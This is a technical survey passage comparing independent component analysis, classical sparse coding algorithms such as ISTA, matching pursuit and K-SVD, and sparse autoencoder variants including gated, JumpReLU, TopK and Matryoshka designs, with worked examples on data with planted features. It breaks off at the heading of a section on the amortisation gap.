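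ICA appears to be missing from the large tests of SAEs on data with planted features. Korznikov et al. and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compare SAE variants, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAEs with sparse coding on up to 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. Liu and Han, who argue for ICA as a first tool for language models, evaluated it on language models rather than on planted data. It is therefore unknown whether each of the few hundred components ICA can return on such data would match a true feature or blend several.

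For independent, equally frequent features with random directions, the kurtosis formula predicts that a reading along a true feature in the 16,384-feature setting has about 13 times the excess kurtosis of a reading along a random direction. With 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, it has only about twice as much. FastICA might therefore find several hundred true features in the larger set, despite the component limit, and very few in the smaller one. This estimate is rough, and it doesn't account for the fact that features in the larger benchmark differ in frequency and fire together.

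## Sparse coding by solving an optimisation problem for each input

Sparse coding searches for a new code for each input, so unlike ICA it can separate more features than there are dimensions. Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced the method in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996). Their inputs were small patches of photographs, and many of the atoms they learned looked like short edges. The usual objective is the one given earlier for sparse inference,

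‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁

but added up over all inputs and minimised over D as well as the codes. Every atom must have length one. Without that rule, as Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) explain in *K-SVD*, training would keep lengthening the atoms. Doubling an atom and halving its coefficients leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves what those coefficients add to the penalty.

Training alternates between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, and rescales the atoms to length one after each dictionary update. Olshausen and Field used gradient descent for both steps, and later algorithms mostly use a faster method for one of them.

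### Finding a code step by step

The simplest widely used solver for the codes is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which Ingrid Daubechies, Michel Defrise and Christine De Mol analysed in 2004. It starts from a code of zeros and repeats

s ← soft(s + t Dᵀ(x − Ds), tλ/2)

Here x − Ds is the residual, the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ gives the inner product of each atom with the residual, and the step adds t times that value to the atom's coefficient. The soft threshold then moves every coefficient towards zero by tλ/2, setting it to zero if it would change sign. The objective never increases if t is at most one divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.

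The three directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees show what the repetition achieves. If only the middle feature is active, with strength one, projecting the input onto the atoms gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so both outer atoms appear active when neither is. The largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so t can be 2/3, and with λ = 0.4 the threshold is 0.13.

| Step | Atom at 0° | Atom at 60° | Atom at 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
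| Projection alone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

After the first step, the residual points along the middle atom with length 0.27. The gradient therefore adds 0.18 to the middle coefficient and 0.09 to each outer one, while the threshold subtracts 0.13 from each of the three. The middle coefficient grows by 0.04 per step, and the outer ones shrink by 0.04 until they reach zero.

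A single projection followed by a threshold of 0.5 would also have set the outer atoms' activations to zero here, but only because the strength was one. At strength two, the projections are 1, 2 and 1, and the same threshold leaves two false activations of 0.5. ISTA still removes them because it subtracts the middle atom's contribution, which grows with the input.

FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that Amir Beck and Marc Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum. Before each step, it moves the code a little further in the direction of its last change. After k steps, the bound on the error in the objective shrinks in proportion to 1/k², compared with 1/k for ISTA, and after 100 steps it is about 25 times smaller. In the small example, FISTA clears the false activations at step five, one step earlier than ISTA.

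The locally competitive algorithm solves the same problem with a circuit of simple units, one per atom. Christopher Rozell and colleagues proposed it in *Sparse coding via thresholding and competition in neural circuits* (2008). The input drives each unit in proportion to its projection onto that unit's atom, and a unit produces output only above a threshold. Each active unit inhibits the others by its output times the cosine between their atoms. In the example, the middle unit settles at an output of 0.8. Each outer unit receives a drive of 0.5 and an inhibition of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which leaves 0.1. This is below the threshold of λ/2 = 0.2, so the outer units output zero, as in ISTA's final code.

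### Choosing atoms one at a time

Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced in 1993, builds the code one atom at a time, without a penalty. In each round it picks the atom with the largest absolute projection and subtracts that atom's contribution. It then repeats on the residual until it has used a set number of atoms or the error is small enough. When only the middle feature is active, it finds the exact code in one round.

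Two active features are harder to recover. Suppose the features at 0 and 60 degrees have strengths 2 and 1. The input's projections onto the atoms at 0, 60 and 120 degrees are 2.5, 2 and −0.5, so matching pursuit gives the first atom a coefficient of 2.5, which is too high because the other feature also projects onto that atom. The remainder is at right angles to the first atom and has a projection of 0.75 onto each of the other two. If matching pursuit then picks the correct atom, at 60 degrees, its coefficients are 2.5 and 0.75, and it needs further rounds to approach 2 and 1.

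Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) recalculates the coefficients after each round by solving a least-squares problem over all the atoms chosen so far. This gives exactly 2 and 1. If OMP breaks the tie the other way, it instead gets 3 units of the first atom and 1 of the third. That code rebuilds the input equally well with the same number of atoms, so reconstruction error and atom count can't be used to identify the correct code. The L1 penalty is lower for the correct code here, because its coefficients add up to 3 instead of 4. But minimising the penalty would still select the 2-and-1 code if the third feature had really been active, and that code would then be wrong.

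### K-SVD

With good codes available, there are several ways to improve the dictionary. The method of optimal directions (MOD) solves for all atoms at once by least squares, which requires inverting a matrix as wide as the dictionary. K-SVD, the algorithm that Aharon and colleagues proposed, updates one atom at a time. (The K in its name is the number of atoms, which this comparison calls N.)

For each atom, K-SVD selects the inputs whose codes use it and subtracts the contributions of all other atoms from them. It then uses the singular value decomposition to find the direction, and its strength in each selected input, that best fit the remainder. K-SVD replaces the atom and its coefficients before moving to the next atom, so later updates use better coefficients, whereas MOD keeps the codes fixed until it has updated the whole dictionary. After a full sweep, a solver such as OMP computes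 new codes.

The restriction to inputs that already use the atom is necessary because otherwise the decomposition would give the atom a non-zero coefficient in nearly every input. The restriction also prevents the sweep from activating an atom in a new input, so K-SVD needs the separate coding stage to correct a bad assignment. If every input may use only one atom, with a coefficient of one, K-SVD reduces to k-means clustering.

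### The planted test of 2006

Aharon and colleagues tested K-SVD on a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions. They generated 1,500 signals, each combining three atoms with uniformly distributed coefficients. The signals had either no noise or noise at 10, 1 or 0.1 per cent of the signal's power (signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 20 and 30 decibels). They compared K-SVD with MOD and with a method by Kenneth Kreutz-Delgado and colleagues that maximises the posterior probability of the dictionary. Each method ran for up to 80 iterations, with 50 trials per condition.

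An atom counted as recovered if its absolute cosine with the nearest learned atom was above 0.99, an angle of less than about 8 degrees. This is much stricter than the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues use. Chance matches above 0.99 are negligible even in 20 dimensions.

Aharon and colleagues claim that K-SVD performed better, but they published the recovery rates for this test only as a graph. They note that the posterior-based method came closer to K-SVD with a dictionary of 30 atoms and more iterations. Their companion paper, *K-SVD and its Non-Negative Variant for Dictionary Design*, reports that K-SVD recovered 94 to 100 per cent of the atoms in a 30-atom dictionary at 20 decibels and above, using 1,000 signals of seven atoms each.

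In *Overcomplete Dictionary Learning with Jacobi Atom Updates*, Irofti and Dumitrescu (2015) repeated the 50-atom test with three, four and five active atoms. They used a faster approximation of K-SVD and averaged the results over 50 runs.

| Active atoms | 10 dB | 20 dB | 30 dB | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 70.1% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 92.7% | 92.9% | 95.0% |

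Increasing the number of active atoms per signal from three to five reduced recovery from 86 to 12 per cent in strong noise, but slightly improved it at signal-to-noise ratios of 20 decibels and above. One likely reason for the improvement is that each atom appears in about 150 signals when five are active, compared with only 90 when three are. Irofti and Dumitrescu also ran more iterations for the denser signals, 225 compared with 81.

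Recovery does depend on the number of signals. *ℓ₁-K-SVD* (2014) reports that, in a test of the same size, K-SVD recovered less than 20 per cent of the atoms from 200 signals, while a variant that measures reconstruction error with absolute values instead of squares recovered 40 per cent.

The choice of update rule mattered much less. Irofti and Dumitrescu compared five algorithms that updated the atoms differently, and their results were within four percentage points of each other in every condition. They suggest that the bottleneck was sparse inference, which all five did with OMP. On patches of real images, however, updating all atoms in parallel gave a reconstruction error about 15 per cent lower than approximate K-SVD with 512 atoms, although it had no advantage on planted data. The image results measure only reconstruction. By contrast, Aharon and colleagues had reported that their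 own parallel version gave worse solutions and took over four times as many iterations.

These tests also made the problem easier by supplying the correct number of active atoms. *Dictionary learning under global sparsity constraint* (2012) relaxed this condition by placing 4,500 non-zero coefficients at random across 1,500 signals, so that each signal had three active atoms on average but the number varied. The paper's algorithm, which limits only the total number of non-zero coefficients, had the highest average recovery of six methods on these signals. When every signal had exactly three active atoms, it came a close second to an L1-based method.

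### When the correct code is guaranteed

For a known dictionary, the classic guarantee depends on its mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. If the input contains no noise and the number of active features satisfies

K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then the true code is the only code that sparse. Both OMP and basis pursuit, which finds the exact reconstruction with the smallest L1 norm, will find it. David Donoho, Michael Elad, Rémi Gribonval and Joel Tropp were among those who established these results in 2003 and 2004. In the plane with three atoms, μ is 0.5 and the bound allows only one active feature, which matches the ambiguity found above.

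The bound is very conservative because it has to hold for the worst possible combination of atoms and is determined by the most similar pair in the dictionary. For three active atoms, it requires every cosine between atoms to be below 0.2, but a random dictionary of 50 atoms in 20 dimensions nearly always contains pairs above 0.6. K-SVD still recovered most of those dictionaries. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, μ is typically about 0.21, so the bound covers only two active features, while the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has about 34. The compressed-sensing estimate K log(N/K) allows far more active atoms because the worst combinations are rare in random dictionaries.

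### When the dictionary is unique

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, asked when the data determine the dictionary uniquely. They require that no two different codes using at most K atoms each produce the same input, which they call the spark condition. Then, given enough suitably varied inputs, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every input exactly from at most K atoms must be the true one, apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

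The case K = 2 shows why, because all inputs that use the same two atoms lie in one plane through the origin. Three inputs that do not all use the same pair almost never lie in one plane through the origin, so three that do almost certainly use the same pair. Once the plane of every pair is known, each atom lies along the line where the planes of two pairs containing it meet.

This argument needs K + 1 inputs for every possible set of active features. For K = 3 and N = 50 there are 19,600 such sets, so it needs 78,400 inputs, about 50 times as many as K-SVD received. For 34 active features out of 16,384, there are around 10¹⁰⁵ sets. This many inputs is sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer point to experiments that succeeded with much less data.

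The theorem applies only to perfect reconstruction at the correct sparsity, so it does not conflict with the poor recovery that Korznikov and colleagues found despite fairly good reconstruction. With noise or a wrong K, even the best-scoring dictionary can be wrong. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) shows this in two dimensions by minimising K-SVD's objective with one atom allowed per signal. The minimum lay exactly on the true atoms when they were perpendicular, but otherwise shifted towards the direction in which the two atoms overlap most. The signals must have contained more than one atom each, because otherwise the true dictionary would have reconstructed them without error and no other could have scored better.

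### Why a search may still miss it

Even when the best dictionary is unique, an algorithm may fail to find it. Finding the dictionary and coefficients together isn't a convex problem, as reordering the atoms shows. Swapping two atoms along with their coefficients gives an equally good solution, but averaging the two solutions gives a dictionary with two identical atoms, each a blend of the originals. In a convex problem, the average would be at least as good as the two solutions. Andreas Tillmann proved in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* (2015) that finding the best dictionary is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always succeed, though random planted data may be much easier than the worst case.

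In the noise-free column of the table of recovery rates, approximate K-SVD missed between 5 and 12 per cent of the true dictionary's atoms, even though that dictionary would have reconstructed the signals perfectly. Local minima may not explain all of these misses, because OMP can choose wrong atoms even with the true dictionary, and the next update would then move the dictionary away from the true one.

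Searches often get stuck with duplicate atoms, and replacing them helps. Aharon and colleagues removed one atom from any pair that became too similar, as well as atoms that few inputs used, and replaced them with the worst-reconstructed signals. *Dictionary learning* (2018) tested replacement in a related algorithm, ITKrM, with 192 planted atoms in 128 dimensions. Without replacement, ITKrM still missed about 1 per cent of the atoms after 100 iterations. Replacing duplicates with random directions reduced this to about 0.1 per cent, and replacing them with directions learned from the residuals recovered every atom within 55 iterations.

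The difference between inference and learning is clearer with larger dictionaries. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found that FISTA recovered codes almost perfectly at every scale they tested when given the true dictionary. When FISTA also had to learn the dictionary, it did well on small problems but failed on large ones. *Beyond SAEs* also uses FISTA throughout training but adds a penalty on similar atoms that are active in the same input. It reports near-perfect recovery of up to 12,288 atoms in 768 dimensions, although its search is not guaranteed to succeed, because the theorem it cites for alternating methods requires starting close to the true dictionary. The two papers generated their data differently, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement.

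### Cost and settings

Each ISTA or FISTA step multiplies once by D and once by Dᵀ. With 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, each product takes about 12.6 million multiplications, roughly as many as running an SAE's encoder once. A hundred steps can therefore take as much computation as 200 encoder passes, although skipping the zero coefficients avoids nearly half of it. Matching pursuit needs one product with Dᵀ for every atom it selects, or about 34 for a typical input in the benchmark. During training, the solver has to repeat this work whenever it revisits an input, because the dictionary has changed.

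The penalty λ affects both the answer and the number of steps needed to reach it. In the three-atom example, λ = 0.4 reduces the true strength from 1 to 0.8, and it would erase any feature with a strength below 0.2. With λ = 0.04 the final strength is 0.98, but ISTA needs 73 steps instead of 6 to remove the false activations, which are still at 0.24 after 20 steps. A comparison that gives every value of λ the same number of steps therefore puts small values at a disadvantage.

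Refitting reduces the conflict. *Beyond SAEs* uses the L1 penalty only to choose the active atoms, then recomputes their strengths without it, which would restore the 0.8 to 1. Refitting can't recover a feature that the penalty has set to zero, and it may strengthen a false activation that remains because the search stopped too early.

Tiny coefficients cause a separate problem for scoring. In the example, L0 falls from 3 at step five to 1 at step six, although the reconstruction hardly changes. O'Neill and colleagues optimise their codes by gradient descent on the penalised error, without a soft threshold, so coefficients that should be zero tend to end up close to zero rather than exactly zero. L0, precision and F1 then depend on the cut-off below which a researcher treats a value as zero. Such small values barely affect the correlation-based MCC.

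## How ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders choose which latents fire

A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for each code with a fixed formula, so coding an input takes one pass through a small network. The encoder first computes one number per latent, called the pre-activation:

π = W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc

An activation function σ turns the pre-activations into the code f, and the decoder rebuilds the input from the code:

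f = σ(π)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec form the learned dictionary, and b_dec corresponds to the constant offset in the planted data. Some designs don't subtract b_dec in the encoder. This doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because b_enc can absorb the missing term.

If a latent's row of W_enc points along a true feature, its pre-activation is the feature's strength plus interference from every other active feature that overlaps with it, so the pre-activation is rarely zero when the feature is absent. SAE variants differ mainly in how σ separates feature strength from interference, and in the loss that trains the network to do so.

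### One input through each rule

Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and active, with strengths 1.0 and 0.6. Feature C is absent, but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.18 with A and 0.2 with B. If the encoder's rows equal the true feature directions, C's latent has a pre-activation of 0.18 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.3 before any bias, while A's and B's latents have 1.0 and 0.6.

ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative values to zero. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. A gated encoder computes two versions of each pre-activation, with different biases, and outputs the second only where the first is positive. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

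| Rule | Setting | A | B | C | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True code | | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | no bias | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| ReLU | bias −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| ReLU | bias −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Gated | gate bias −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| JumpReLU | threshold 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK | k = 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| TopK | k = 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
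| TopK | k = 3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

A ReLU latent can suppress interference only through its bias, which also lowers its output when its feature is present. Biases can differ between latents, but interference affects every latent, so the table uses the same bias for all.

If B had a strength of 0.2, C's pre-activation would be 0.22, and TopK with k = 2 would keep C and drop B. JumpReLU could still keep B and drop C, with a threshold of 0.1 for B's latent and 0.3 for C's, because each latent learns its own threshold. None of the four rules subtracts the interference as ISTA does, but matching pursuit SAEs do subtract it, because they use matching pursuit as their encoder.

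### ReLU and shrinkage

The standard SAE uses ReLU and minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the same objective as sparse coding. In both, every atom must have length one.

The L1 penalty makes the activations too small. For one feature of strength x and one latent with activation s, the loss is

(x − s)² + λ|s|

For positive s, the loss (x − s)² + λs has derivative −2(x − s) + λ, which is zero at s = x − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a true strength of x = 1 therefore gives an activation of 0.8. An activation of 1 would have a penalty of 0.40 and no error, while 0.8 has a penalty of 0.32 and a squared error of 0.04, for a total of 0.36. If x is below λ/2, the best activation is zero.

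Researchers call this error shrinkage or feature suppression. A ReLU latent with a bias of −λ/2 reproduces it exactly, so the row with a bias of −0.2 shows the example at λ = 0.4. In that row, shrinkage lowers each true feature by 0.2, but C still fires. Stopping C from firing this way requires λ = 0.6, which lowers each true feature by 0.3.

Wright and Sharkey's *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (2024) derives the same formula from a toy example, in which a single feature in one dimension has strength one with probability p and is otherwise absent. The best activation is 1 − c/2 regardless of p, where c is the penalty weight. In d dimensions, with the squared error divided by d as in many implementations, a feature of strength g receives an activation of g − cd/2. Every feature loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share and the weakest fall to zero.

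This planted example is hypothetical. Wright and Sharkey took all their measurements on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations, where their settings (c = 0.002) imply a loss of about 0.51 per active feature. In the first five layers, the SAE's reconstructions were on average 84 to 89 per cent as long as the inputs. They then froze the encoder, so that the same latents kept firing on the same inputs, and retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each latent without the penalty. This raised the ratio to between 92 and 98 per cent and reduced the squared error by 9 per cent.

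However, the length ratio overstates shrinkage. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out that even without shrinkage, an imperfect SAE's reconstructions are shorter than its inputs, because they lack whatever the SAE failed to capture. If the error makes up a quarter of the inputs' squared length, unbiased reconstructions are about 87 per cent as long as the inputs. The improvement after retraining is better evidence of shrinkage, because the same latents fired before and after.

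From their small example, Wright and Sharkey expected weak latents to need more rescaling than strong ones, and expected no relationship between rescaling and firing frequency. Weak latents did need more rescaling, but so did frequent ones. The correlation between the scaling factor and the logarithm of firing frequency was 0.79, and 0.65 after controlling for strength. Wright and Sharkey did not build a planted data set with many overlapping features, which would have let them vary frequency separately from strength.

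Shrinkage barely affects most recovery scores. MCC and MMCS, when computed on the dictionary, compare only directions, and F1 counts any positive activation as firing. Multiplying all activations by 0.8 would change none of these scores, and on centred data that the SAE otherwise reconstructs perfectly, it would lower explained variance by only about 4 percentage points. Recall does fall when the penalty removes a weak feature completely. Shrinkage also makes activations a less accurate measure of how strongly a feature is active.

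### Gated SAEs

An ordinary encoder uses one number both to detect a feature and to estimate its strength. The L1 penalty is useful for detection but biases the estimate, so the gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separates the two:

f = 1[W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0] ⊙ ReLU(W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag)

The first factor is 1 for each latent whose gate is open and 0 for the others. The second factor estimates the latents' strengths, and ⊙ multiplies the two factors elementwise.

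Two full matrices would double the size of the encoder, so the two paths share their directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive number, exp(r). A gated SAE has only two more parameters per latent than a standard one, the scale r and the second bias. Learning the two matrices separately gave slightly worse results.

With shared directions, the gated encoder computes the same function as a JumpReLU encoder. The gate opens when w_gate·(x − b_dec) is above −b_gate. Multiplying both sides by exp(r) and adding b_mag shows that this happens when the magnitude pre-activation exceeds

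θ = b_mag − exp(r) b_gate

In the example, b_mag and r are zero and b_gate is −0.4, so θ is 0.4 and the gated and JumpReLU rows of the table agree.

Training the gate is harder because a step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues get around this by applying training terms to the gate's pre-activation before the step, and minimise

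‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π_gate))‖²

The first term of the gated autoencoder's loss is the error of its actual reconstruction. The second penalises positive gate values. The third, an auxiliary loss, is the error when the same gate values are used to reconstruct the input through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without this third term, the penalty could close every gate.

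The second and third terms together form the standard ReLU SAE loss, so the gate values shrink too. This does little harm, because only their signs affect the output. Freezing the decoder copy keeps the penalised reconstruction from altering the dictionary, and unfreezing it made results worse. Running the decoder twice adds about 50 per cent to the computation per training step.

One measure of an SAE's bias is the number by which its reconstructions must be divided to minimise their squared error. This number is 1 for an unbiased SAE and less than 1 if the SAE shrinks its reconstructions. On attention outputs in layer 6 of Gemma-7B, a language model from Google, a standard SAE with an L0 of 15 scored 0.72 and a gated SAE with an L0 of 16 scored 1.01.

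Correcting the latents' strengths explains only a small part of the gated SAE's advantage. On a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues froze a standard SAE's encoder and decoder directions and retrained only the scale and shift of its latents' strengths. This removed the shrinkage but left most of the gap in reconstruction quality with the gated SAE. They conclude that the gated SAE also learned better directions, though the experiment could not show whether these were closer to true features.

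### JumpReLU and the straight-through estimate

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, keep a single encoder path and learn the threshold θ of each latent directly. They replace the L1 penalty with the number of active latents:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, whether its activation is 0.5 or 5. It therefore doesn't push activations to be smaller, but it does affect which latents fire. If an isolated latent has an accurate pre-activation z, using it adds λ to the loss and leaving it out adds z² in error. The best threshold is therefore √λ, so the same λ has a different effect than it would under an L1 penalty. The threshold of 0.4 in the example corresponds to λ = 0.16, whereas λ = 0.4 would raise the threshold to 0.63 and remove feature B.

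Learning θ is difficult for the same reason as training the gate. Moving the threshold slightly changes nothing for a single input unless its pre-activation lies exactly there, so the gradient is zero. Averaged over many inputs, however, the loss changes smoothly, because raising θ switches the latent off for a few inputs just above the old threshold. The gradient of this average is

(average error added by switching off − λ) × p(θ)

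where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. If those borderline activations are worth less than λ, gradient descent raises θ, and if they are worth more, it lowers θ. Activations caused by interference are worth less than nothing, since switching them off usually reduces the error. A latent with many of them near its threshold will therefore end up with a threshold above √λ.

The method estimates this quantity from a batch with a straight-through estimator. The forward pass applies the real jump, and the backward pass replaces its derivative with one that is non-zero only in a narrow window around θ. Within a window of width ε, the substitute derivative with respect to θ is −1/ε for the step function and −θ/ε for the JumpReLU output. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that averaging these substitute derivatives over a batch is equivalent to estimating p(θ) by counting the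 inputs that fall in the window.

They used ε = 0.001 on activations scaled to a mean square of one. If a latent's pre-activations were spread evenly between −1 and 1, only one input in 2,000 would affect its threshold, or about two in a batch of 4,096. A wider window would make the estimate less noisy by using more inputs, but some would be too far from the threshold to be representative.

The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds. Reconstruction error alone trains the other parameters, so the dictionary avoids the direct bias that an L1 penalty causes. As with L1, a researcher can't set L0 directly and must find a λ that gives the desired value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso automated this search on their planted benchmark with a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches its target.

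### TopK and dead latents

TopK removes the need for this tuning by keeping only the k largest pre-activations for each input, which fixes L0. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted this rule from earlier work by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey. Because the rule already enforces sparsity, the main loss is just the squared error.

Activations should not shrink if their size is not penalised. To check this, Gao and colleagues kept each SAE's decoder and choice of active latents fixed and solved for the activations that minimised the squared error. These were larger on average than the encoder's activations in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Using them closed only part of the reconstruction gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, much as the scale-and-shift experiment had done for gated SAEs. Both tests used language models, but data with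 known features would have allowed a direct comparison of activations with the features' true strengths.

A latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so a latent whose pre-activation is too small on every input may never recover. Researchers call such a latent dead. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90 per cent of latents were dead when they took no countermeasures.

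They used two remedies. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each latent initially responds to its own direction. An auxiliary loss also gives dead latents something to learn. It takes the error e = x − x̂ left by the main reconstruction, selects the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (usually 512), and rebuilds the error from them as ê. The term added to the main loss is

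α‖e − ê‖²

with α usually 1/32. Dead latents then learn directions that the active ones have missed. With both remedies, only 7 per cent of the latents in a 16-million-latent SAE trained on GPT-4 were dead. This auxiliary loss has a different purpose from the one in gated SAEs, which trains the gate.

TopK's fixed count suits some planted data better than others. O'Neill and colleagues activate exactly K features per sample, so a TopK SAE with k = K always allows the right number of latents to fire. In the 3,200-feature data of Korznikov and colleagues, the number of active features per sample averages 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. At k = 20, even a TopK encoder that ranked every active feature above every absent one would miss about 1.8 active features per sample. If it always fired 20 latents, about 1.8 of them would be false, and its precision and recall, pooled over all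 latents, could each reach only about 0.91. Gao and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested constraining the average count instead.

### BatchTopK

In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n inputs, however many come from each input. Suppose the input from the worked example shares a batch with one containing four features at strengths 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. TopK with k = 3 would keep the interference of 0.3 on the first input and drop the feature at 0.5 from the second. BatchTopK would keep the six largest values overall, which are the six true features as long as interference on the second input stays below 0.5.

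In a BatchTopK SAE, the code for one input depends on the other inputs in its batch, which is inconvenient after training. BatchTopK SAEs therefore switch to a fixed threshold, calculated by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. They then work like JumpReLU SAEs in which every latent has the same threshold. In one BatchTopK SAE trained on a language model, the number of active latents ranged from one to more than 80 per input. The smallest counts occurred on the marker that begins each text, where an activation contains little information.

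*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) also pools the selection, but across the layers of a model. It does this for transcoders, which predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input, and applies the same pooled rule to dead latents in its auxiliary loss.

### Matryoshka SAEs and absorption

None of these rules prevents a sparse but incorrect code from reconstructing the input perfectly. Suppose a child feature, such as "comma", occurs only together with a parent feature, "punctuation mark". If both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the correct code uses two latents and has an L1 norm of 2. But a single latent can reconstruct their sum if it learns the direction halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.71 to each, which gives an L1 norm of 1.41 and an L0 of 1. The parent's latent then fires only when the child is absent, an error that researchers call feature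 absorption.

*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduced absorption on data with planted features. The post reports that absorption occurred when features fired together, and that it could occur even if they did not always do so, depending on the strength of the sparsity penalty. When the features' relative strengths varied, the parent's latent sometimes fired weakly instead of staying off.

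Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to discourage absorption. They order the latents and choose several prefix lengths m, the largest of which covers the whole dictionary. Each prefix has to reconstruct the input by itself:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m uses only the first m latents. The usual sparsity and auxiliary terms still apply, and the activation function can be ReLU or BatchTopK.

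Suppose the first prefix contains the parent's latent but not the child's. When both features are present and the parent's latent does not fire, this prefix reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2, compared with 1 when the parent's latent fires. The nested loss therefore penalizes leaving the parent's latent off, and the child's latent only has to reconstruct what is missing.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on a planted tree of features in 20 dimensions, in which a child feature could appear only with its parent. They compared a Matryoshka SAE using ReLU with a standard SAE, giving each as many latents as there were true features. In the standard SAE, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever a child was active, and the latents of parents and children had similar directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent kept firing, and the latents' directions were close to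 the true ones, with small overlaps. The planted tree had the structure that the nested loss was designed for, so the test does not measure how well the method works on independent features.

### Planted evidence on gated SAEs

There is little evidence on gated SAEs from data with planted features. The large tests of 2026 mostly compare newer variants, and the three described here include no gated SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same five types for its 35 planted-data SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues test TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs.

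The gated paper includes a small example, similar to planted data, in which a feature is present in half of the inputs. When the feature is absent, interference gives its latent a normally distributed pre-activation with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When it is present, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 0.5. A ReLU that cuts off at zero gives the correct strengths but also fires on half of the inputs without the feature, so its F1 is 0.80. Moving the cut-off to 1 reduces false firing to 16 per cent of those inputs and misses about 2 per cent of the feature's appearances, which raises F1 to 0.92.

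The ReLU now outputs only the amount above the new cut-off, so a value of 2 comes out as 1. Multiplying its output by 1.8 is the best correction, but this still leaves an average squared error of about 0.2 when the feature is present. A gated or JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 outputs those strengths without distortion. It fires on exactly the same inputs as the shifted ReLU, so its F1 is also 0.92, and a planted test scored only by F1 would miss this advantage. According to the paper, the example had not been tested empirically, and it assumes an encoder direction that training would have to find.

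Results for JumpReLU SAEs are the closest substitute for results on gated SAEs, because a trained gated encoder with shared directions computes the same kind of function. They can show what a gated SAE can represent, but they are weaker evidence about which dictionary it would learn, because gated SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty on the gate and JumpReLU SAEs learn their thresholds with an L0 penalty.

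## Autoencoder encoders against per-input optimisation

An SAE encoder computes each code in one pass, while sparse coding optimises the code for each input over many iterations. Researchers call the accuracy lost by using a trained encoder the amortisation gap, because training spreads (amortises) the computation needed for inference over all inputs. An SAE can also fail because its dictionary is wrong, in which case a better encoder may not help.

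### The amortisation-gap theorem

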